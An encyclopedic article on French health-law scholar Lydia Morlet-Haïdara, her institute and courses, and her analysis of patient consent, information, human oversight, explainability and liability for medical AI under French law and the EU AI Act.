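# Lydia Morlet-Haïdara: French health-law scholar and her work on medical AI

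## Career in private law and health law, and the turn to AI

Lydia Morlet-Haïdara is a French private-law scholar at Université Paris Cité, where she directs the Institut Droit et Santé (IDS), a research unit in health law. She teaches and speaks on patients' rights, compensation for medical accidents and, in recent years, medical AI, meaning software that learns from data and helps prevent, diagnose or treat illness.

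### Training and posts

A search found no source for where Morlet-Haïdara studied law, for the title, year, university or supervisor of her doctorate, for any later qualification, or for the dates of her appointments.

The course page for Université Paris Cité's *DU Droit et santé numérique*, updated on 20 July 2026, lists Morlet-Haïdara as "Professeure des Universités", a full professor, in private law and criminal sciences. French universities group all private-law scholars under that double label, so it doesn't mean that she works on crime. She was previously a maître de conférences, a tenured teaching and research post one rank below professor, at Paris Descartes, which has since become part of Université Paris Cité. Pages that still give her that title are out of date. Some pages also shorten her surname to Morlet.

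### What she teaches

Morlet-Haïdara runs several *diplômes d'université* (DU), diplomas that a French university awards in its own name, mostly to people already in work. One of them, Université Paris Cité's *DU Contentieux médical (en elearning)*, covers medical litigation and takes 105 hours, all online. The university scheduled the 2025-26 course to open on 19 December 2025 and the exam for 26 September 2026. Lawyers can use the diploma towards a specialisation in medical liability or bodily injury, and health professionals can use it towards recognition as experts. Of those who enrolled in 2021-22, 60.6% passed.

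The first 35 hours cover the growth of health-care lawsuits, the big public-health scandals, the rules of a trial and the different kinds of liability. A later module starts from the Kouchner Act, the law of 4 March 2002 on patients' rights and compensation for medical accidents, and from what the syllabus calls the need to reaffirm fault-based liability in medicine. Under fault-based liability, a doctor pays only if he or she did something wrong. The module then covers the duties a doctor can breach, such as informing the patient, obtaining consent and keeping medical information confidential. A separate 28 hours cover special cases, including defective products, hospital infections, vaccination, end-of-life care and disputes over health data.

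All of this work involves bodily-injury law (*dommage corporel*), the rules for assessing and compensating physical harm to a person. If a patient comes out of an operation with a damaged nerve, for example, the surgeon, the hospital or the maker of a device may be liable. If nobody was at fault and the harm is serious enough, public money may cover it, an arrangement that French law calls national solidarity. A medical expert examines the patient and describes the injury, including the after-effects that will remain once the patient's condition has settled. Lawyers then divide that description into separate losses, such as the cost of care, missed earnings, pain, or a hand that no longer closes properly. They usually work from the Dintilhac list, an inventory of losses that a working group drew up in 2005 and that courts follow although no statute requires them to. Each loss gets its own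 sum, and the total should compensate for the whole harm and no more. Finally, the payers settle accounts among themselves. A health-insurance fund that has already paid the hospital bills, for example, can claim the money back from whoever is liable.

Other French courses and conferences define the field similarly. Université de Poitiers' *Diplôme d'Université Réparation juridique du dommage corporel* covers expert assessments, the principles of compensation and the medicine of after-effects. The conference proceedings *Quelle prise en charge des dommages corporels au XXIe siècle ?* (2020) range more widely, with papers on the scheme for work accidents and occupational disease, social protection for moral suffering, and private insurance against everyday accidents. Morlet-Haïdara's litigation diploma has a 14-hour module on reparation that covers compensable losses, insurance, the claims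 of third-party payers, group actions, and harm that affects many people at once.

The second diploma, Université Paris Cité's *DU Santé, droit et société*, is more elementary and is meant for health students and professionals who have never studied law. Its six 20-hour modules are taught mostly in the evening. One covers the principles of liability, and the others cover subjects such as economics, public policy and administrative law.

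Morlet-Haïdara edited a collection on medical risk, solidarity and insurance with Sophie Hocquet-Berg and Timothy James, according to James's CV, which EHESP, the French school of public health, has put online. The collection appeared in April 2023, after a conference at the IDS that January. It marked twenty years of the About Act of December 2002, which moved the cost of the most serious hospital infections from insurers to national solidarity.

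### The Institut Droit et Santé

The IDS dates from 2005. On 1 January 2014 it became the first unit devoted to law and health to receive the label of Inserm, the French national institute for health and medical research, which renewed the label in 2018. These dates come from the *Rapport d'évaluation de l'unité IDS* (2024) by Hcéres, the national body that evaluates French research units.

At the end of 2022 the unit had 64 people, of whom 28 were doctoral students and only 21 were permanent staff: seven professors, twelve maîtres de conférences and two support staff. None was an Inserm researcher, despite the unit's Inserm label. By the time of the evaluation, the holder of the one full-time support post was on leave. The unit also publishes the *Journal du Droit de la Santé et de l'Assurance-Maladie* (JDSAM), an open-access journal that it founded in 2013 and that has more than 6,000 subscribers.

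Anne Laude and Didier Tabuteau led the institute before Morlet-Haïdara. She then directed it jointly with Caroline Le Goffic, whose term ran from May 2019 to September 2021, and has directed it alone since. The national register of research units (RNSR), in its entry *IDS Institut droit et sante*, dates her directorship from 1 January 2019 but keeps Laude in post until 31 December 2019. Those dates look rounded for administrative purposes, so May 2019 is the safer starting date. The entry, which the register's staff last updated on 13 October 2025, names Morlet-Haïdara as the only current director. The podcast producer MedShake Studio also introduces her as director in an undated interview that was online by March 2026. No later source names a successor, so she very probably still holds the post.

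A committee of four experts interviewed the unit's members by video on 9 November 2023 for the evaluation, and Hcéres published the result on 23 January 2024. The committee called the unit's output remarkable for its size and its network of partners a model to follow. It counted more than 50 books and more than 1,500 articles. The article count should be read with some caution because it includes short notes on court decisions and pieces for professional magazines. Both numbers cover the whole unit and don't show Morlet-Haïdara's own share. The committee came closest to assessing her when it remarked that the management was very committed and worked for the group.

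The partners include the national association of lawyers for victims of bodily injury, which chose the IDS as the place to launch its own framework for assessing such harm. The committee also singled out the unit's expertise in new health technologies, which it credited to a few especially involved researchers it did not name.

The committee criticised the unit fairly sharply. Members did little real joint research, and many publications, such as those on property, vehicle and life insurance, had only a faint connection with health. The unit had three broad research themes and was about to add a fourth, but it had not ranked them by priority even though its staff was shrinking. The committee advised it to choose among them and suggested that digital health might then take priority.

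It also found that a lack of specialists in public law and EU law seriously handicapped the unit. This gap matters for work on medical AI because the AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, is EU law, as are the main rules on personal data and medical devices. Public law is also relevant because French administrative courts hear claims against public hospitals. A unit of private lawyers is better placed to work out how an injured patient gets compensated than to interpret the European texts that a manufacturer must obey. This was the position in late 2023, and the institute may have recruited since.

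### The steps towards AI

Morlet-Haïdara is thought to have published an article on AI in health and liability in JDSAM no. 21, in 2018, but no source found so far confirms this. The documented turn to AI therefore begins in 2019, with the institute rather than with her personally.

In 2019 the IDS and other laboratories won €20,000 from a university funding scheme for a project called "Quelle régulation pour l'intelligence artificielle ?" (how should AI be regulated?). The money paid for a series of conferences. It is the only competitive grant that Hcéres credits the unit with winning in the period, and the evaluators mentioned it more than once when they urged the institute to apply for more. They did not record who wrote the application.

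The first step towards AI that bears Morlet-Haïdara's name is a masterclass on AI and health. According to his CV on the EHESP site, James, then a doctoral student at the IDS, taught in it under her direction in 2020/21 and gave a talk whose title referred to a new law of liability for AI systems in health. He was already working on AI liability when she began to organise teaching on AI. He had been writing a thesis since 2019 on compensation for harm caused by AI, supervised by Luc Grynbaum, and had published on the subject in JDSAM by December 2020.

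On 20 June 2024, Morlet-Haïdara gave a talk as director of the IDS on the French and European rules for AI in health. Her slides are available as Morlet-Haïdara (2024), *La régulation de l'intelligence artificielle en santé en France et en Europe*. One of her headings describes the European framework as still under construction because the EU didn't publish the AI Act in its official journal until about three weeks later. Her interview with MedShake Studio, in which the host Anca Petre asks her about the small part patients play in developing medical AI, took place after the talk and before the end of March 2026.

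Université Paris Cité scheduled the first round of its new DU in law and digital health from October 2026 to August 2027, with one day a month in a classroom and online sessions in the other weeks. Morlet-Haïdara runs it with James, who is now a maître de conférences. The teaching team has twenty-one other members, including her former co-director Le Goffic. Of the 99 hours of lectures, the largest block, 25 hours, covers what digital tools change for care providers, and another 20 hours cover the protection and use of health data. By the end, students should be able to assess the civil and criminal liability of those who design and use such tools, and to anticipate the effects of the AI Act. The published syllabus of the older litigation diploma has a unit on health data but none on AI.

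The new course fits the evaluators' 2024 suggestion that digital health should come first, though no source connects the two. The weakness they identified also affects the course, since three of the main texts on the programme are EU regulations and both people in charge are private lawyers.

Morlet-Haïdara does not seem to have explained in public why she took up AI. Her 2024 slides start with the rules, and the published description of the interview doesn't mention her reasons either. Her earlier field suggests one reason, though this is an inference. If a diagnostic program misses a tumour, a lawyer will want to know whether the doctor told the patient about the program, whether the doctor was wrong to rely on it, whether the product was defective and where the data behind it came from. The litigation diploma has a unit on the general form of each of these problems, so a specialist in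 medical accidents could take up AI without changing fields.

The institute and the university may also have influenced her turn to AI. Technology was already one of the institute's three research themes, and the university was funding work on AI regulation in the same year that she became co-director. The two explanations could both be true, and the documents don't show how much each mattered. If she did publish an article on AI and liability in 2018, which is unconfirmed, her interest came before both the grant and the directorship.

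## What patients are owed when a doctor uses AI

Morlet-Haïdara began her June 2024 talk with the patient before turning to data, devices and the AI Act. She discussed consent, information, human oversight and explainability. Human oversight means that a person can supervise, override or stop an AI system. Explainability means that someone can give an understandable account of why the system produced a result. Her slides often have only one line per argument, so a reader has to guess at some of her reasons.

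An invented consultation makes it easier to judge each notion. A woman shows a dermatologist a mole on her back. The dermatologist photographs it and analyses the picture with a certified program that estimates the risk of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The program estimates a high risk. The dermatologist has examined the mole through a magnifying lens, thinks it is harmless and wants to check it again in three months.

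### Consent

Article L. 1111-4 of the French Public Health Code requires a patient's consent to any medical act, treatment, intervention or investigation. Morlet-Haïdara argues that in principle this doesn't include the use of AI, because AI is only a tool for giving care. On this view, a patient who consents to an examination doesn't have to consent separately to the program used in it.

Her other argument comes from article L. 4001-3, which the bioethics law of 2 August 2021 added to the code. It concerns the health professional "who decides to use" a medical device that has learned from massive data. She reasons that if the professional decides, the patient doesn't have to consent. This argument is fairly weak, because a surgeon also decides to propose an operation and still needs the patient's agreement. The comparison with a tool is more convincing.

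*Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (Renner, Valois and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result for practical reasons. It is a draft guide from the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), the public body that certifies hospitals, and the CNIL, the data-protection authority. The consultation on it ran from 5 March to 16 April 2026, according to *Guide HAS/CNIL* (2026), a notice from AP-HP, the Paris public hospitals. The draft advises against asking for specific consent in routine care, because consent is cumbersome to collect and patient and professional are not on an equal footing. Under the draft, informing patients fairly and letting them object is enough in most cases. Photographs that identify a person are an exception, because the civil code requires consent to them. A close-up of a mole on the back probably identifies nobody, but a picture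 of a lesion on the face might.

Morlet-Haïdara adds that the European texts don't mention consent to AI. That is true of ordinary care, but the final AI Act requires consent for tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions.

France Assos Santé, a patients' federation of nearly 100 national associations, asks for more in the first part of its manifesto, *L'intelligence artificielle au chevet des malades ?* (2024). It wants patients to be able to give or withdraw their agreement to the use of AI, with a safe and effective alternative if they need one. That alternative is difficult to guarantee. A patient loses little by refusing the mole program, because the dermatologist can examine the mole without it. But Renner and colleagues point out that some procedures can no longer be done without AI, and they treat refusal mainly as a risk for staff to reduce by explaining better.

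Morlet-Haïdara writes that patients may need to consent "tomorrow" to care that an autonomous AI carries out. She asks when that will be but doesn't suggest an answer.

### Information, before and after

In Morlet-Haïdara's account, the duty to inform covers much of what consent does not. Article L. 1111-2 imposes this duty in general terms. Article L. 4001-3 requires the professional to ensure that the patient "has been informed" of the use of AI and, where appropriate, told of the resulting interpretation. Morlet-Haïdara argues that patients should be informed before the act, so that they can object, and told the result afterwards, which she calls essential when the analyses diverge.

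The law is weaker on timing than Morlet-Haïdara would like. The National Assembly twice adopted a version that required the professional to inform the patient *au préalable* (beforehand). The bill's rapporteur proposed both versions, in Berta (2020), *Amendement n° 1469*, and Berta (2021), *Amendement n° 1042*. The article Morlet-Haïdara quotes omits those two words. She reports a consensus in favour of prior information, but also poor practice and some doubt, which the omission may partly explain. The scope also narrowed, from any algorithmic processing that had learned from massive data in the 2020 version to only medical devices in the 2021 version. A program that merely drafts the consultation report can therefore fall outside the article.

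According to Renner and colleagues, the texts needed to implement article L. 4001-3 were still in preparation in February 2026, more than four years after the law was passed. In the meantime, they propose three levels of information. Every patient would get a general notice, such as a poster in the waiting room. Patients whose care involves a diagnostic aid would also get a sentence in their report or file naming the system and the doctor in charge. Uses that carry a particular risk would require a full explanation beforehand. The woman with the mole would probably get the poster and the sentence. Neither would satisfy Morlet-Haïdara, because the woman wouldn't learn from the poster that the program will examine her mole that day, and she would get the sentence too late to object.

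In a June leaflet, HAS (2026) tells patients that professionals must inform them when using AI in their care. Patients' representatives seem to want this too. In a survey by the think tank Cercle P, 77% of them said professionals should always tell patients (*IA en santé*, 2025), but the survey covered only 35 people at a Pfizer event. Pfizer France founded Cercle P, and Morlet-Haïdara is a member.

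In the consultation, the information about the result matters most. Suppose the dermatologist tells the woman only that her mole is harmless and that she should come back in three months. If she knew that the program had flagged a high risk, she might ask for a biopsy or a second opinion instead of agreeing to wait. Article L. 4001-3 doesn't settle whether she must be told about the disagreement, because "the resulting interpretation" could mean the program's score or the doctor's conclusion. Renner and colleagues recommend that doctors record such disagreements and their reasons in the patient's file where necessary. The record helps if there is a dispute later, but Morlet-Haïdara is right that the patient needs to know while she can still choose.

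She ends by criticizing European law, which in her view provides for informing the user, meaning the doctor or hospital, but not the patient. Whether that criticism is fair depends on how the AI Act classifies medical AI.

### Medical AI under the AI Act

Snitem (2025), the French medical-device industry association, describes the Act's four levels of risk. Article 5 prohibits practices with unacceptable risks. High-risk systems are lawful if they meet a long list of requirements. Limited-risk systems, such as ordinary chatbots, are subject to transparency duties under article 50, and minimal-risk systems are unrestricted. Morlet-Haïdara thinks almost all AI in health is high-risk.

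For diagnostic software she is right, because of how the Act connects with medical-device certification. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. ANSM, the French medicines agency, gives the example of a program that calculates a patient's insulin dose from blood-sugar readings. European law sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. AI devices fall between IIa and III, according to Snitem's *Logiciels et intelligence artificielle (IA) en santé* (2021), and Morlet-Haïdara says they are often in IIb. In those classes, a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices, must give its approval before the maker can apply the CE mark and sell the product. Her slides wrongly add a final validation by ANSM, which monitors devices on the market but doesn't approve each one.

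According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the AI Act automatically treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. Some class I devices, which their makers certify themselves, may fall outside this rule. Annex III of the Act separately lists high-risk uses, including sorting emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public health services.

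In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties that matter most here, because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late. The 2026 application date that Morlet-Haïdara gave is therefore no longer correct for those duties. The dates below come from *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, and from the amended article 113 in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

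| Rules | Example | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | The model behind ChatGPT | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency (article 50) | A chatbot that answers patients | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | Sorting emergency patients | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | The mole program | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |

If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the last deadline, Cuatrecasas explains, it can keep selling that model without the extra duties until it significantly changes the design. The Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 where device law already protects people well enough for some of the Act's requirements to be limited. The new article 2(13), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows this for articles 9 to 15, including human oversight in article 14. A separate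 proposal from December 2025 would go further and make device law the main framework for medical AI.

Morlet-Haïdara also wrote, wrongly, that the Act doesn't apply to openly available AI such as ChatGPT (see the table). But she has a point about medical use, because a general chatbot isn't a medical device if its maker gives it no medical purpose. No notified body has then checked it, and article L. 4001-3 doesn't cover it. A dermatologist who pasted the photograph into such a chatbot for a diagnosis would be in a weak legal position. Renner and colleagues warn that AI with a medical purpose needs a CE mark before clinical use, apart from narrow exceptions such as devices that a hospital makes for itself. A user who changes a system's purpose also risks taking on the provider's legal duties.

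Her complaint that the Act leaves out the patient is too broad. The regulation, dated 13 June 2024, a week before her talk, gives rights to the people affected. Article 26(11) requires whoever uses an Annex III system to tell people when it makes or assists decisions about them. Article 85 lets people complain to the authority that supervises the market, and article 86 gives them a right to an explanation of certain decisions. But articles 26(11) and 86 apply to Annex III systems, and the mole program is high-risk as a product under Annex I, so neither article would help the woman. For most diagnostic AI, Morlet-Haïdara is right in substance that the duty to tell the patient comes from French law. The summary of her later interview with MedShake Studio contains a milder and more accurate criticism, that European rules protect patients but don't encourage them to take part.

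### Human oversight

Morlet-Haïdara traces the principle of human oversight to data-protection law. Article 47 of France's 1978 data-protection act forbids decisions based solely on automated processing, and article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, entitles people to human intervention. The national ethics committee then argued for the principle, which it called *garantie humaine*, during the reform that led to the 2021 bioethics law.

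She finds the result disappointing. She doesn't explain why in her slides, but article L. 4001-3 is about informing people, giving professionals access to results and making systems explainable, and nothing in it requires a person to check the machine. Cécile Théard-Jallu, a lawyer quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin, presents the same article as a way to keep humans in control and at the heart of the decision. Parliament may have intended that, but Morlet-Haïdara's view is closer to the text of the article.

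She is happier with article 14 of the AI Act, which requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the person in charge can understand their limits, notice anomalies, ignore a result or stop the system. The article also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. She notes that doctors may also have a duty to monitor the system, and concludes that oversight is a good principle but hard to put into practice.

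Article 14 is meant to let a dermatologist overrule the program's score for a mole. The harder case is a tired dermatologist who accepts every score, because the file will look the same whether or not he or she thought about it. EU case law requires more than a simple validation, but Renner and colleagues say that there is no standard yet for how to organise the check. They leave open who should do it, with what qualifications, and when, but recommend that a professional review every result where the consequences for the patient are serious.

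Article 14 won't apply to medical devices before August 2028, so patients depend on older law for now. Renner and colleagues conclude from the GDPR and the Public Health Code that fully automated decisions about care are unlawful. On their reading, even a screening programme couldn't let AI clear apparently healthy cases without a professional looking at them. This partly answers the question about autonomous AI that Morlet-Haïdara left open. Allowing fully automated decisions would require a change in the law, and Renner and colleagues want a democratic debate before that happens.

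David Gruson, the founder of Ethik-IA, is more confident about human oversight. In 2018, Ethik-IA called for a duty to tell patients beforehand about the use of AI and for a principle of *garantie humaine*. Gruson argues in *Systèmes d'information en santé ; intelligence artificielle et Garantie Humaine*, a short piece in the JDSAM, the journal of Morlet-Haïdara's institute, that human oversight of the treatments an algorithm recommends or chooses is essential to protect the individual. He expects the spread of AI to bring more extensive legal duties of supervision.

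The two agree on the principle, and Ethik-IA's practical answer to her doubts is to organise panels (*collèges de garantie humaine*) that supervise how a tool is used and propose corrections. Hélène Marin, its executive director, told France Assos Santé that a 2024 specification from AFNOR, the French standards body, sets out the method and provides for patients' representatives on the panels. Such a panel could discover that the mole program works badly on dark skin, but it couldn't tell the woman that afternoon whether her dermatologist was right. *Le principe de garantie humaine du numérique en santé*, a dissertation based on seven interviews with designers and health professionals, found that the principle protects doctors and patients only partially. The sample is small, but the finding supports Morlet-Haïdara's caution.

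France Assos Santé insists that AI should remain an aid and that the professional should make the decision. It also wants hospitals to track errors through panels or ethics committees. Catherine Simonin, a member who represents patients in Occitanie, described complaints to hospitals' users' commissions from patients whose spinal fractures had gone undiagnosed. She said such fractures are apparently harder for AI to detect, and she wanted radiologists to do more checks. Gérard Perrier, another member, has sat on these panels as a patients' representative. He said the other panel members accepted the representatives well but could easily forget them, and he asked that representatives have more than a symbolic role.

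### Explainability

Morlet-Haïdara is most pessimistic about explainability. French law already requires transparency about algorithms that public authorities use, such as Parcoursup, the university admissions platform. She argues that publishing the source code wouldn't be enough in health, because people need to understand the machine's decision. Article L. 4001-3 requires designers to make the system's workings explainable to "users", but she thinks this means the doctor more than the patient. She is also uneasy about making health professionals responsible for the explanation, because some systems are black boxes and it isn't always possible to say why a particular image produced a particular score. She concludes that the law doesn't guarantee patients a right to explainability.

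That conclusion still holds for the mole. Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't cover the program, and the GDPR's right to an account of the logic concerns automated decisions, whereas here the dermatologist decided. The woman would have a stronger claim to an explanation of the program if nobody had checked its answer.

France Assos Santé has a more useful idea of what an explanation is for. It accepts that neither doctors nor patients can follow all of a complex system's reasoning. Patients, it points out, don't ask about the physics of an MRI scan, but they do want to know why they need one and how the result will affect their care. They should likewise hear what the AI is expected to add and what biases might affect the result. The general duty to inform in article L. 1111-2 arguably covers much of this already, since it includes the examinations and treatments a doctor proposes. The dermatologist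 may be unable to say why the program scored the mole as it did, but can still tell the woman that the score was high, how often the program is wrong on moles like hers if the maker has supplied that figure, why a closer look suggested otherwise, and that a biopsy would settle the matter.

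## Who is liable when medical AI causes harm

Morlet-Haïdara's only known written views on liability for medical AI are on one slide of her June 2024 talk. A search found neither a longer text nor the unconfirmed 2018 article. On the slide, she comments on two European proposals, one about defective products and one about AI. She considers it a good thing, in view of the Kouchner Act, that the AI proposal keeps fault-based liability, so understanding her view requires knowing the French rules. She doesn't discuss whom an injured patient should sue, or whether an AI system should have legal personality, meaning that it could own assets and owe damages itself.

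### The French rules

Article L. 1142-1 of the Public Health Code, which comes from the Kouchner Act, makes health professionals and hospitals liable for harm from prevention, diagnosis or care only if they were at fault. The main exceptions are defective health products and infections caught in a hospital or clinic. To prove that a wrong diagnosis was a fault, the patient has to show that a careful practitioner, with the knowledge available at the time, would have done better. A patient of a self-employed doctor sues that doctor, while a patient of a public hospital normally sues the hospital.

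Under the product liability rules in articles 1245 and following of the Civil Code, a producer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it did nothing wrong. The patient must prove the harm, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can legitimately expect. The producer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge that existed when it put the product into circulation.

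If nobody is liable, a public body called ONIAM may pay compensation in the name of national solidarity. The harm must come directly from an act of prevention, diagnosis or care, and its consequences must be abnormal given the patient's health and how it was likely to develop. The harm must also be serious, which usually means that the patient has a permanent impairment of more than 24%, or has been off work or lost at least half of normal functioning for six months in a row or six months out of twelve. In exceptional cases ONIAM also pays people who can never return to their occupation or whose living conditions are very severely disrupted.

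None of these rules mentions AI. Timothy James told a 2023 conference that Parliament had not seen fit to create a special regime, so the ordinary law applies. According to *Lettre Santé*, a newsletter from the law firm Simon Associés that reported the talks, he and Alexandra Mendoza-Caminade, a law professor in Toulouse, also said that the machine itself can't be liable. They reasoned that its autonomy is only partial, so responsibility stays with professionals, hospitals and producers. No source shows whether Morlet-Haïdara shares these views.

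### A missed tumour

Suppose a man has a chest scan because of a cough. An AI tool is supposed to mark suspicious spots, and a radiologist writes the report, which mentions nothing abnormal. A year later the man has advanced lung cancer. An expert reviews the first scan and finds a nine-millimetre nodule.

No one caused the patient's cancer, so he can't claim for all its consequences. If someone is liable, French courts compensate him for the chance he lost. If experts think prompt treatment would have given him a 70% chance of survival and he now has 30%, he has lost 40 percentage points. With total losses of €300,000, he would get roughly €120,000.

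If the tool marked nothing and the radiologist agreed with it, whether the radiologist was at fault depends on whether a careful colleague would have seen the nodule. The radiologist still had to read the scan, so the tool's failure to mark the nodule is no excuse.

James thinks this proof will become harder because, as AI systems take over more of the work, harm will come more from the algorithm and less from the doctor's own actions, and a very reliable system is difficult to contradict. He suggests that victims look instead at what the professional still controls: whether to use AI, how to set it up, what to do with its results and how to maintain it. In the example, the man's lawyer might find that the department had set the tool to ignore anything under ten millimetres, which would be much easier to prove than a failure of eyesight. James warns, however, that a patient must still establish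 a "direct and certain" causal link between the fault and the harm, even though the AI system comes between them.

Beroujon (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Usage de l'intelligence artificielle par le médecin*. He sees no legal revolution so far, but thinks the doctor's fault is hard to identify in practice. Official guidance may help a little, because courts use it to decide what a careful professional would have done. HAS and the CNIL adopted the final version of their guide on 18 November 2026, according to the doctors' news site Egora. The guide adds no duties, but it addresses who must validate an AI-written report.

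If the tool did mark the nodule and the radiologist dismissed the alert, the court would again ask what a careful colleague would have done, perhaps ordered another scan in three months. Dismissing an alert isn't a fault in itself, since these tools produce false alarms and doctors are there to filter them. But the patient is in a much stronger position here, because the software may have kept a record of the alert. The radiologist has a defence if they wrote down a sensible reason for dismissing it, and will have trouble without one.

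This gives radiologists an incentive to agree with the tool, because wrongly disagreeing may leave a time-stamped record, while wrongly agreeing leaves little trace. James expected the threat of liability to push professionals towards accepting the results of the best systems. If that happens, the human check meant to benefit patients becomes weaker and fault becomes harder to prove.

The last case is a defective tool. Missing one tumour doesn't make a tool defective, because no detection software finds everything. If the maker announced that the tool finds 95 nodules out of 100, the man's may be one of the other five. But if an update had made the tool unreliable on scans from one brand of machine, or if its real detection rate were 70%, the man could sue the producer without proving fault. Article 1245-13 of the Civil Code would prevent the producer from reducing what it owes him by arguing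 that the radiologist should have noticed the nodule. The producer could only ask the radiologist for a contribution afterwards.

In 2012 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held that care providers who use a medical product they didn't make are liable only for fault. That makes it less clear than Beroujon suggests that a radiologist must also answer to the patient for a defect in the AI. He argues that the doctor must, because the patient has no contract with anyone else. But since 2003 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, has made public hospitals pay for failures of their equipment even when they aren't at fault. So a patient harmed by a defective program could have an easy claim if he was treated in a public hospital, but a difficult one if he was treated in a private practice, because he would have to pursue the software company.

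If the radiologist was careful and the tool wasn't defective, the man would turn to ONIAM, but he would very probably get no compensation, however ill he is. Article L. 1142-1 mentions acts of diagnosis, but this fits someone injured by the examination itself, such as a patient whose bowel is perforated during a colonoscopy. The scan didn't injure this man. His cancer spread as an untreated cancer usually does, so the outcome isn't abnormal given his illness. French law would treat him the same way if no AI had been involved.

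In the Senate report *IA et santé*, Redon-Sarrazy and Ventalon (2024) write that if machines read scans automatically, nobody could blame the radiologist for a missed tumour, and liability would move to the supplier. They find this less likely and less attractive than doctors working with better tools. It would probably require a change in the law, and it would help patients less than it seems to, because they would have to prove a defect instead of a fault.

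Criminal law adds little here. At the 2023 conference, the lawyer Mario-Pierre Stasi discussed a surgeon who operated a robot remotely and tore a patient's pulmonary artery because the camera gave a poor view of the angle. According to Simon Associés, he thought involuntary manslaughter was a possible charge, depending on who had failed to do what. The charge is harder to apply to a missed tumour. The radiologist would be only an indirect cause of the death, so a conviction would require a particularly serious fault. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the delay killed the patient, when often they can show only that the patient lost a chance of survival.

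### The revised Product Liability Directive

The first proposal on Morlet-Haïdara's slide became Directive (EU) 2024/2853 in October 2024. She described it as not specific to AI but better suited to it and more protective of victims, which remains true of the final text. The directive settles an old dispute by treating software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also takes account of a system's ability to keep learning after its sale, and it keeps manufacturers liable for defects caused by updates under their control. Morlet-Haïdara attributes this adaptation to generative AI, "which can evolve alone", but generative systems such as chatbots do not always keep learning after release, and non-generative ones such as scan readers can.

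Under article 10 of the adopted directive, a breach of the AI Act leads only to a presumption of defect, which the manufacturer can rebut. The patient must first demonstrate the breach, and the rule broken must be a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the kind of harm the patient suffered. The 2022 proposal already contained this last condition. Morlet-Haïdara writes that the text makes it possible to presume a defect, but she goes too far in adding, in brackets, that any breach of the AI Act will constitute one.

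In the example, if the maker breached the AI Act by training the tool on unsuitable data, and the tool misses small nodules as a result, the man could probably rely on the presumption. He couldn't if the maker only left its address off the product, because an address doesn't prevent missed tumours. The AI Act's requirements for such tools don't apply until August 2028, so until then a patient would have to look for a breach of medical-device law.

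The directive offers other ways to prove a defect, which may be more useful. As Morlet-Haïdara noted, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the patient has made a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. It can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows they are likely and the technology makes them excessively difficult to prove. This presumption seems well suited to AI that reads scans in ways that can't be inspected. But courts must protect trade secrets and keep disclosure proportionate. In 2023, Mendoza-Caminade doubted that disclosure under the other proposal, which had the same limits, would achieve much, given how much less patients know than those who hold the documents, and her doubt applies to the directive too.

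France has until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive, and no source found so far shows whether it has done so. If it is late, patients can't invoke the directive directly against a private company, although French judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Even if France meets the deadline, the new rules won't apply to most current tools, because they cover only products placed on the market or put into service after that date. A patient whose scan was processed by a program sold in 2025 would rely on the old rules.

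### The withdrawn AI liability directive

The second proposal, of September 2022, would have helped people who sue on the basis of fault. Morlet-Haïdara commented that it wasn't specific to health, that it kept the requirement of fault, and that it contained presumptions to make compensation easier. In her summary of these presumptions, a breach of the AI Act would lead to a presumption that the AI had caused the damage.

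That last point is wrong, judging by Simon Associés' account of article 4 of the proposal. The claimant had to show that the AI's output, or its failure to produce one, had caused the damage. The court could then presume that the defendant's fault had caused that output or failure. If a hospital had neglected to maintain the scan reader, for example, the man would still have had to prove that the missing alert deprived him of his chance of recovery, but not that poor maintenance was why the alert was missing. Businesses objected strongly even to this limited presumption.

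The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. No European rule now sets out how to prove fault when AI is involved. The revised Product Liability Directive covers only manufacturers and other businesses in the supply chain, so a claim against a radiologist for carelessness depends on national law alone.

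Losing the proposal matters less than it seems for the missed tumour, because it would have done little for our patient, whose radiologist made the final decision. A recital excluded cases in which an AI only gave information or advice and a human then decided, on the ground that these are no harder to prove than ordinary cases. James's account of reliable systems and deferential doctors suggests that this was too optimistic. The proposal would have mattered more for systems that act on their own, such as a pump that adjusts insulin doses. French judges can already order an expert assessment or the production of documents before a trial, and they can infer a causal link from strong and consistent evidence.

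### Whether AI needs its own regime

The withdrawal leaves unchanged the French fault rule that Morlet-Haïdara wanted to protect. The case against her preference is that if fault is hard to find and a defect is hard to prove, injured patients get no compensation for harm from a risk that others took. Hospitals and software companies choose to use AI and gain from it, while patients have no say in how it works. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. Another solution would be a compensation fund. France already has a model in ONIAM's special schemes for the victims of certain medicines, such as the epilepsy drug valproate.

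In *The development of AI in the health field*, Cayol rejects the most ambitious version of this view, in which increasingly "strong" AI requires a legal revolution, with its own liability regime and perhaps legal personality. She thinks simple adjustments to ordinary liability and product liability are enough. *L'intelligence artificielle en santé* treats French law as usable but the liability question as unresolved.

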